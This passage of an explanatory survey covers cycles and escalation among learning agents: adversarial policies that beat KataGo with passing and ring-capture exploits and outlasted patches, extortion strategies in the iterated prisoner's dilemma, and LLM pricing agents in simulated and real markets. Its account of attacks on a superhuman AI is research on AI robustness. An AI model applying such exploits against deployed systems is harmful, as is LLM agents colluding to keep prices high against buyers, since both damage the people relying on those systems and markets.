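Tests against unfamiliar opponents are better evidence of progress. Over the rounds, champions could beat or draw with a growing share of 317 other human-written warriors. This held for every history length, even when newcomers faced only the latest champion, although those contests cycled much more often. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones.

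The champions of the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by each champion's scores against the 317 human warriors. The effect was weak, appearing only when they pooled many runs, and at the fitted rate full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The champions' code did not become more alike, so different programs were producing similar results. Within a run, later champions also changed less from round to round, but this is partly automatic, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing set of opponents.

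### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

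Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents whose only goal was to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so its model of the opponent was nearly exact. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

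Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train the Go program KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

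Researchers repeated the attack on the repaired version of KataGo and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

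This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour a move on a fast home computer. Wang and co-authors also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary also learned to set traps that a deeper search would miss. When KataGo played with little search, its fatal mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the earliest possible capture. When KataGo used 10 million visits and lost to a more fully trained adversary, the mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture.

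One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, though by a much smaller margin than against the passing adversary. The adversary then played over 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, so these results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have made much difference.

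A person can also use the attack. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the same server. The expert also won after letting the program place nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

### Patches and new attacks

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 test games against KataGo at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against patched versions, it started winning again.

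In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested further patches against new attacks. In the table, a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day, and each attack's total includes the GPU-days used to train the earlier attack it started from.

| KataGo version | KataGo's training, GPU-days | Attacker's training, GPU-days | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
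|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | 21,681 | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 75% |

The patches stopped the attacks they were made for. Wu added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% by May. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games by getting KataGo to form a larger, longer ring. It still won 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attackers needed only 9% to 13% as much training as their targets.

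They also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. A separate adversary got it to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search. After the February patch, it won none of 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the ring problem came from the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top human players, yet an adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original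 adversary, which had never played against the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional design. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring. They can't rule out that a larger transformer would do better.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

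A person has to find an attack before adding its positions to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues also tried automating both attack and defense. They ran nine rounds, starting with the unpatched 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the defender first trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

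Every attacker played every defender, as in a cross-play table. With at least 16 visits, a defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Attackers also beat defenders from earlier rounds. Early attacks did not start working again on late defenders, as some would have if the contest had been rotating. The defenders' training data still contained games from every earlier round, which helped them retain their defenses against old attacks. The attackers' training data no longer included their older games, so a method that beat the newest defender evidently worked on its predecessors too.

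The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but those defenders were not robust, because the attacker from round 9 beat all of them. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on a mediocre version of the attack, much as AlphaStar's exploiters may have stopped finding weaknesses.

These are the costs of the nine rounds:

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days |
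|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Each agent continued training from its predecessor, so total training kept rising on both sides, while each new agent kept its advantage over earlier ones. That fits escalation rather than rotation. However, the amount of training in each round did not rise steadily, and the researchers cut several rounds short to save computing. Nine such rounds can't show how fast the training needed for a new attack would grow.

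Defending against a known attack took little compute, and training the attacks took 18 times as much. But the defender had to stop every attack, because a single one that worked was enough to beat it. The last attacker won 59% of games against the last defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker took 26% as much compute as training the defender, including KataGo's original training and the attackers used to harden it.

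Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had not played against the intermediate defenders. It had less than 5% of the defender's training, yet it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, which is well above superhuman level. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. A second new attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The nine rounds had therefore made attacks with little training much less effective against deep search. However, the original adversary had made little progress for a long time before it suddenly began to win at high visits, and a new attacker with more training might do the same.

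All these attackers still used rings, differing in details such as the size of the group inside the ring. A person who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, but the defenders learned to counter each variant without learning the general idea.

Hardening the program also made it weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the unpatched 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games. This creates another three-way cycle, in which the unpatched network beats the hardened one, which beats the original adversary, which beats the unpatched network. A table of attackers against defenders can't show this cycle because it leaves out games between two defenders. Attackers and defenders can therefore escalate against each other and still form a cycle when every agent plays every other.

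### Do cycles vanish at high skill?

Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds in part that real games become less cyclic as players improve. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on how one measures skill. If one measures it by results against people, KataGo is at the top and the adversary is near the bottom. The cycle then spans the whole range of skill and provides little evidence about contests between strong players.

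Nash clustering, the measure used to support the hypothesis, gives a different result. Suppose KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. The Nash equilibrium over these three players assigns a probability of 34% to KataGo, 32% to the amateur and 34% to the adversary, so all three belong to the top cluster. Without the adversary, KataGo would be alone in that cluster, so leaving out one strategy can make the tip of the spinning top look much narrower than it is.

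The hypothesis could still be true near perfect play, because a perfect Go player would beat or match all three. But KataGo would then have to be much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests. A superhuman rating would also not be enough to show that a program had reached the level of play where cycles are rare.

The ring attack also works on several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which learned in a similar way. This fits Cebra and Strang's point that strong programs can be easy to rank because they are alike.

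### Have Go programs become robust since?

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, the month in which KataGo began releasing larger and stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of those. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as evidence that strong agents have exploitable weaknesses. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the Go experiments, wrote that the new attack on the hardened program and the attack on the vision transformer both belong to the ring family. The developer gave little weight to which variant a particular adversary happens to find.

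Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, so that a defender could train on many more of them. They also suggest policy-space response oracles, which might discover the ring attack without human help and remove the weakness through training. A defender could also keep learning after its release. In all the Go experiments, the attacker could train for as long as its budget lasted against a program that never changed in response.

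## Learning agents in social dilemmas and simulated markets

The Go attackers could gain only what KataGo lost. In a general-sum game, two players can both gain by not exploiting each other, and a player can outscore every opponent yet still earn less than players who cooperate.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

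| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish defection. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action.

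Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. In one of their examples, player X's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times player Y's. X needs to remember only the last round:

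| Last round (X, Y) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | X's gain minus three times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, X's chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 22/26. Both players gained 2 in that round, and 2 − (3 × 2) is −4. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the changes average zero over a long game. The last column must then average zero too, which means X gains three times as much as Y whatever Y does.

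| Y's behaviour | X's average payoff | Y's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Press and Dyson call this extortion. Y does best by always cooperating, although X then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. A longer memory doesn't help Y. In simulations where X demanded five times Y's gain, Y adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. X always ended up with its maximum score of 3.94, and Y with 1.59. Like the optimiser that profits from a no-regret learner, X benefits because its opponent adapts without taking into account why X behaves as it does.

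If Y understands X's strategy, it can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that X will demand less. This works only if X monitors Y's play and adjusts its strategy in response. If X's strategy is fixed, refusing lowers Y's score without reducing X's demands.

### Why extortion does not last

Extorters do badly against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once two extorters both defect, they keep defecting forever and earn 1 each per round. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* that other strategies can therefore invade a population of extorters. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates earns 1.91 per round from each extorter, nearly twice what extorters earn from each other.

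Extorters do not necessarily disappear. In a population of only extorters and unconditional cooperators, the replicator equation leads to four extorters for every five cooperators. But extorters gain nothing against tit for tat. Tit for tat makes both players' gains equal, while an extorter makes its own gain three times its opponent's, so both gains must be zero.

Adami and Hintze's main example is a related strategy that holds its opponent's average payoff at 2 whatever the opponent does. They matched this controlling strategy with Pavlov, which repeats its last action after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. The table gives the row strategy's average payoff:

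| | Against the controlling strategy | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling strategy | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The controlling strategy beats Pavlov by 0.45 a round in every match. But both strategies earn 2 a round against the controlling strategy, and Pavlov earns more against itself than the controlling strategy earns against Pavlov. Pavlov therefore does better in any mixed population, and under the replicator equation it takes over from any starting share.

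Mutation also threatens the controlling strategy. Adami and Hintze started 40 simulated populations with this strategy and let its probabilities mutate. Over about 500 generations, the populations evolved towards a generous cooperator. The controlling strategy slightly outperforms this cooperator when neither can mutate, but most of its mutants lose the exact probabilities that give it control.

Extorters could avoid the first problem by recognising one another and cooperating among themselves. Adami and Hintze found that this can make extorters stable, but expect the advantage to be brief because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

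### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Cooperation can also be unstable. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak studied finite populations with three strategies and occasional mutations. The populations cycled from always defecting to tit for tat to always cooperating and back again, even though universal defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only state in which any player who switches strategy alone does worse.

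The row player's total payoffs in a ten-round game show how this can happen:

| | Always defect | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns slightly less than they do. But if the share of tit-for-tat players rises above 1 in 17 by chance, they earn enough from one another to outperform the defectors. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so the cooperators' share can drift up by chance. When it passes 44%, a new defector earns more than anyone else.

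In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy directly beats the one it replaces. In this cycle, the first step needs a lucky start and the second happens purely by random drift, so the cycle requires a population small enough for chance to matter. The stage of the cycle also matters more than in rock-paper-scissors, because everyone earns 30 when the population cooperates and 10 when it defects.

Mistakes can also break up cooperation, since one accidental defection can trap two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a generous version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives a defection is more stable when mistakes occur.

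### Extorters that keep learning

Two extorters end up defecting against each other if their strategies are fixed, but may not if they keep learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 1 point per round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

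Each learner played half its training games against another learner. It played the other half against fixed agents, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The learner saw all the earlier moves of a game but had to infer what kind of opponent it faced. Under these conditions, the learners learned to cooperate with each other.

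To find out why, Weis and colleagues ran the process in separate steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed agents. It learned to identify its opponent from the early rounds and move to a best response within the same game, without any change to its network.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by steering its adjustments, so that it cooperated on unfair terms.
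3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative. Training reinforced this change, and both moved towards cooperation.

In the half-and-half pool, the fixed agents make it worthwhile for learners to adapt during a game, and other learners can then extort those that adapt. This gives the learners a reason to move away from constant defection, and extorting each other leads them to cooperate.

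Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues told each learner which opponent it faced, so it no longer had to infer this from the opponent's moves. In the other, they removed the fixed agents, so the learners no longer had to adapt to a variety of opponents. Both experiments ended in mutual defection.

The third step was less reliable with one of the two training methods, under which some pairs of extorters began to cooperate and then returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Cooperation also depends on both agents continuing to learn. In the second step, an agent that could adapt within a game but not between games could be extorted, so agents that have learned to cooperate may still be vulnerable to someone who trains an exploiter against a frozen copy.

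### Agents that read each other's programs

Weis and colleagues' agents had to infer opponents' strategies from the opponents' moves. In an open-source game, players instead submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. A program can therefore be written to cooperate only if its opponent's code will cooperate in return, which can make defection unprofitable even in a single round. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own program.

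Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The programs played for ten rounds, then each agent read its opponent's latest program and wrote a new one. Each contest had ten such stages.

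Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They then put the average payoffs of the three types into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, every starting mixture led to a population of pure payoff maximisers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mixture.

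The programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, while those for the Coin Game became more complex before declining slightly in complexity at the end. The rise in complexity could be a sign of escalation, but it doesn't show that later programs would have beaten earlier ones. The replicator equation can't show this either, because it compares the three sets of instructions rather than successive programs.

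### Language models as sellers

When the players are rival sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which sellers offer the same product and the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 sales per period, or splits them with any sellers that tie. The product costs 0.10 to supply, customers will pay up to 0.36, and most sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices in that range.

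If two sellers both charge 0.36, each sells 500 units and earns 130. If one drops its price by one step, to 0.347, it makes all the sales and earns 247. Undercutting remains worthwhile until the price reaches 0.126, where a seller earns 13 whether it shares the market or undercuts. The equilibrium prices are therefore 0.126 and the two steps below it.

Standard learning algorithms usually reach equilibrium eventually. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings were at equilibrium prices after 10 million periods.

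The language-model sellers, most of which used Gemini 3 Flash, behaved differently depending on their setup. Each setup has a code made of two letters and a number. The first letter is P if the model outputs one price and D if it outputs a probability distribution over the 21 prices. The second is R if the model receives the raw record of past periods and S if it receives a summary. The number is how many periods pass between decisions.

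| Code | Output | History | Decides every |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 | One price | Raw record of 100 periods | Period |
| P-S-1 | One price | Summary of 100 periods | Period |
| D-S-1 | Distribution | Summary of 100 periods | Period |
| D-S-25 | Distribution | Summary of 75 periods | 25 periods |
| D-S-50 | Distribution | Summary of 150 periods | 50 periods |

Whether a seller can see its rival's prices is a separate setting.

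### Profiting from slow learners

D-S-25 earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, averaged over ten runs of 2,000 periods. It did so mainly by undercutting its rival. Near the end of the runs, it charged less in 57% to 60% of periods and more in 28% to 38%.

The language model's rivals were still far from settling on stable prices, since learners of this kind typically needed about 600,000 periods to reach equilibrium when they played only each other. The results therefore show that the language model adapted faster, but not that it would keep its advantage.

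D-S-25 does not seem to need a model of its opponent to do this. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple rule that mostly repeats its recent prices, favours the profitable ones and only occasionally tries slightly higher prices. The rule reproduced D-S-25's final prices with an average error of 0.020, lower than that of any alternative they tried.

A learner that observes its rival's price and has the demand function can calculate what every possible price would have earned, so it learns much faster. Bichler and colleagues tested such learners against P-R-1. One of them kept its price a step or two below P-R-1's high prices and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, P-R-1 stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to around 0.19. Against a version of fictitious play that gives recent prices more weight, P-R-1 earned 46% of the profit over 100 periods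 but only about 35% in the last 40.

Most of the evidence for an advantage over slow learners comes from D-S-25, while these limits come from P-R-1. P-R-1 also earned 63% against one slow learner, but in a single run. The comparison suggests the advantage depends on having a slow opponent, although it doesn't show how D-S-25 would do against the faster learners.

P-R-1 can also use an opponent's habits to raise both sellers' profits. One simple opponent raised its price by one step whenever it made a sale and otherwise lowered it by one step. From the third period on, P-R-1 matched this opponent's price exactly. Each tie gave the opponent half the sales, so it raised its price again, and both sellers reached the maximum price by period 21.

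### Anchoring and undercutting

Two P-R-1 sellers kept prices high, while two D-S-25 or two D-S-50 sellers soon drove them down to the equilibrium range. In a second market with differing products, Bichler and colleagues changed the settings one at a time. Prices stayed high when sellers were asked for a distribution of prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the equilibrium price.

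Mixed pairs produced a wider range of results. The table covers the last 100 periods of four 300-period runs. P-R-1 could see its rival's prices in all four runs.

| P-R-1's rival | Can the rival see P-R-1's price? | Average selling price | Rival's share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-S-1 | Yes | 0.356 | 66% |
| D-S-1 | No | 0.26 | 71% |
| P-S-1 | Yes | 0.28 | 86% |
| P-S-1 | No | 0.25 | 25% |

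In the first run, P-R-1 charged the maximum in all of those 100 periods. D-S-1 matched it two-thirds of the time and undercut it by one step in the rest. Average profit per period was therefore about 169 for D-S-1 and 87 for P-R-1. P-R-1 was being exploited, but it still earned far more than the 13 it could expect at the top of the equilibrium range. A seller therefore has a reason to tolerate a rival that undercuts it only some of the time.

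When D-S-1 could not see P-R-1's price, prices moved in cycles. P-R-1 set a high price, and D-S-1 learned from its own sales that it could charge more. P-R-1 then briefly undercut D-S-1 to win back customers before returning to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. It resembles an Edgeworth cycle, in which rivals undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Researchers have also observed price cycles on Amazon.

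Prices were not always lower with more sellers. Three P-R-1 sellers went through repeated price falls and recoveries, while four settled at the maximum price and split the profit equally. Three-seller markets that mixed P-R-1 and D-S-1 ended at or near equilibrium prices. Each result comes from one run, so the runs show that high prices and cycles can occur but not how often, and chance could account for much of the difference between markets.

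### Revising skills against stored opponents

A seller or bidder that changes its strategy while its rivals change theirs cannot easily tell whether the change helped. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, addressed this problem with a method called OASE. Each agent is a language model with a short list of written skills, such as a rule to bid 90% of what an item is worth to it. In each generation, the method works as follows:

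1. An editor model proposes four revisions of an agent's skills.
2. Each revision and the current version play under the same 64 conditions, including the same random draws, against opponents from the last eight generations.
3. The agent keeps its current skills unless a revision raises its average payoff by at least 0.005.

Policy-space response oracles also use stored strategies, but OASE only chooses among small edits and does not look for a full best response.

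Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with agents that rewrote their skills after each generation without testing the changes. They ran each method 20 times for 15 generations. In an auction with four bidders, where the equilibrium is to bid 75% of the item's value, the final distance from equilibrium was 0.057 with OASE and 0.133 without testing. In a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, the final distances were 0.065 and 0.077.

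The Cournot agents moved closer to equilibrium under both methods, but the auction agents using OASE mostly just avoided drifting away from it. Zhang and colleagues caution that neither result proves long-run convergence. OASE accepted fewer than one edit per generation across its four agents, compared with about four without testing. An agent that hardly changes will stay near any good starting point, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from better edits and how much from fewer edits.

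### Who pays for cooperation

In Bichler and colleagues' single-product market, each sale creates a surplus of 0.26, and the price determines how buyers and sellers divide it. Buyers kept 95% of the surplus when two D-S-25 or two D-S-50 sellers competed, but only 15% when two P-R-1 sellers did. When D-S-25 undercut the standard learners, buyers kept 72% to 84%. Buyers can therefore do much better when one seller exploits another than when the two cooperate.

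The same conflict arises when buyers cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language models bid for a resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid. In a game with two bidders, the whole resource was worth 2 to each of them. At equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5. In one game the agents had lowered their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 before the third round, which reduced the operator's revenue from 1 to 0.3 and raised the bidders' combined profit from 1 to 1.7.

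These agents cooperated after Yao and colleagues told them that everyone would benefit from lower bids and instructed them to signal cooperation and punish opponents who exploited it. When the researchers told agents to consider only the current round, play converged to the Nash equilibrium.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found high prices without such instructions. Language models such as GPT-4, which is now several generations old, chose how much to produce and how much to invest. They held back production, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level. (The abstract gives the figure as 200% above equilibrium, which would be three times.)

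Deshpande and Jacobson then made some firms best-respond to the previous period's market. Changing only the few largest firms was enough to bring prices down to the equilibrium level, even though the remaining firms still used language models. A firm that best-responds produces more whenever its rivals hold back, so those rivals cannot keep prices high by restricting output.

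## Pricing, bidding and trading software in real markets

Researchers can restart a simulated market with different sellers, but a real market leaves them only a record, usually of prices or bids and rarely of the strategies that produced them. Prices can cycle because sellers keep changing strategy to exploit one another, or because each seller follows a fixed rule that reacts to the other's latest price. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know what the software did by itself and what people changed.

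### Bids that climb and collapse

Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, sold advertising places alongside search results. Advertisers bid for a keyword, and higher bids won higher places. The auction was first-price, meaning that advertisers paid their own bid for each click on their link. They could change their bids at any time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give an example in which a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another:

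1. The first advertiser bids 60 cents, and the second takes the top place with 61.
2. The first can't profitably go higher. It will be in second place whatever it bids, so it drops to the minimum of 5 cents.
3. The second now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, and lowers its bid too.
4. The first can retake the top place for 7 cents. They outbid each other a cent at a time, for more than 50 steps, until the first reaches its limit and drops again.

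Overture also offered software that did this automatically. Advertisers entered the most they would pay for a click. The program raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest place within that limit, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing a place. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined all the bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003, and found the sawtooth pattern of climbs and drops for most keywords most of the time.

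The programs followed instructions to get the highest place they could afford, and neither learned nor best-responded. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one at the top. For each click the top place would bring, the first advertiser therefore earns 0.777 × 55, or about 43 cents, by staying second at the minimum bid. The top place earns more than this only if it costs less than about 17 cents per click. A best-responding advertiser would stop competing for the top place at that price, but the software kept bidding up to 60 cents. Only people adapted, by choosing limits, buying bidding tools and hiring consultants.

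### Did the cycles cost Overture money?

If there were only one advertising place, the cycling bids in the example would bring in about 33 cents a click on average. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, would bring in 60 cents. This suggests that cycling nearly halved revenue, but real pages have several places.

Edelman and Ostrovsky therefore estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the losses its presence causes the others. Advertisers have no reason to misstate what a click is worth to them there. The researchers took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for a click, and assumed that everyone would bid truthfully.

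For popular keywords, those averaging ten or more bidders, the alternative would have raised revenue by about 7%. Averaged over all keywords, it would have brought in only 66% of what Overture earned. These figures are lower limits, because advertisers may value clicks at more than they ever bid, but they don't clearly show that cycling cost Overture money on the less popular keywords.

The two-advertiser example helps to explain the difference. When there are two places and the second advertiser takes the top one, the first loses only 22.3% of the clicks it could have had, each worth 60 cents. The alternative auction would charge the second advertiser about 13 cents a click for this, plus a minimum charge, while the top bid in the cycle averages about 33 cents. With few bidders and similar places, truthful bidding brings in little money.

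The cycles also meant that the advertiser that valued the top place most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two advertisers competed for it.

### What happened under second-price rules

Google and later Yahoo moved to rules based on the second-price auction. Under these rules, an advertiser pays only enough to beat the next bid, so it has no need to lower its own bid when a rival drops out, which removes one cause of the sawtooth pattern in bids.

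Advertisers continued to swap places. For 12 days in March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords on Yahoo and Google about every seven minutes. On each search engine, an advertisement stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes. Two sites kept replacing each other at the top of Yahoo's results for "mesothelioma", usually within 21 minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly lost the top place and regained it by the next check, while its rival took much longer to respond. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that the first advertiser used fast software. They had no data on the bids, so they could not confirm that bids were cycling. Some rankings hardly moved, and Travelocity held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout.

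Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, analyzed bids for only one keyword under first-price rules, on Overture in 2002, and one under second-price rules, on the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2009. They used a statistical model to sort the bids into climbing and collapsing phases.

| | Overture, first-price | Baidu, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bids in a climb | 16.7 | 6.8 |
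| Average number of bids in a collapse | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Estimated length of a cycle | 29 hours | 8 hours |

The lengths in hours are probably too short. Zhang and Feng multiplied the number of bids by the median gap between them, but a few gaps were very long. Using the average gap instead gives about 85 hours for Overture and 28 for Baidu.

Bids can cycle under a second-price rule because the lower bid affects what the higher bidder pays. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 and another $3. The lower bidder pays the minimum either way, so it can raise its bid to just below $5 and make its rival pay nearly that much. Advertisers call this bid jamming. If the two value clicks about equally, the higher bidder eventually does better by dropping its bid to the minimum, and then bids start rising again.

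Zhang and Feng's theory of second-price cycles assumes that advertisers like to raise a rival's costs when doing so is free. It predicts less cycling if the top place attracts few extra clicks, or if one advertiser values clicks much more than the other and so can pay to stay on top. The auction rule therefore changes how and when bids cycle, but a second-price rule does not guarantee that they settle.

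They could not tell how many of these advertisers used software, though the bids did not arrive at the regular intervals typical of automated bidding. Any software would still have been carrying out strategies that people had chosen. In Zhang and Feng's model, those strategies form an equilibrium, so they stay the same while the bids rise and fall indefinitely.

### Edgeworth cycles

Sellers can produce the same pattern upside down in the Edgeworth cycles mentioned earlier, in which they undercut each other and then suddenly raise prices. The economist Francis Edgeworth described these cycles in 1925.

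Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that a price cycle can be an equilibrium between two firms that take turns setting prices. Once the price has fallen near cost, both firms want it to go up, but the first to raise its price loses its sales until the other follows. Each therefore waits, choosing at random when to raise its price. Economists have found such cycles at petrol stations.

Price cycles do not require randomness. In a model by Allison and Sacks (2025), the firm with more existing customers is the first to give in and charge them a high price. Depending on market conditions, prices may keep cycling or eventually settle.

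### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Amazon lists different sellers' offers of the same product on one page, with a prominent "Buy Box" that sends the buyer to one of them. Cheaper offers are much more likely to win the box, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut one another. Many use repricing software, which tracks rivals' prices and changes the seller's own according to a rule.

The economist Leon Musolff studied the effects of this software. Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, estimates that sellers who adopted it cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. The online appendix, in which Musolff reports the effects by day, shows that the market took time to follow:

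| Days since the seller switched on the software | Seller's price | Price in the Buy Box | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
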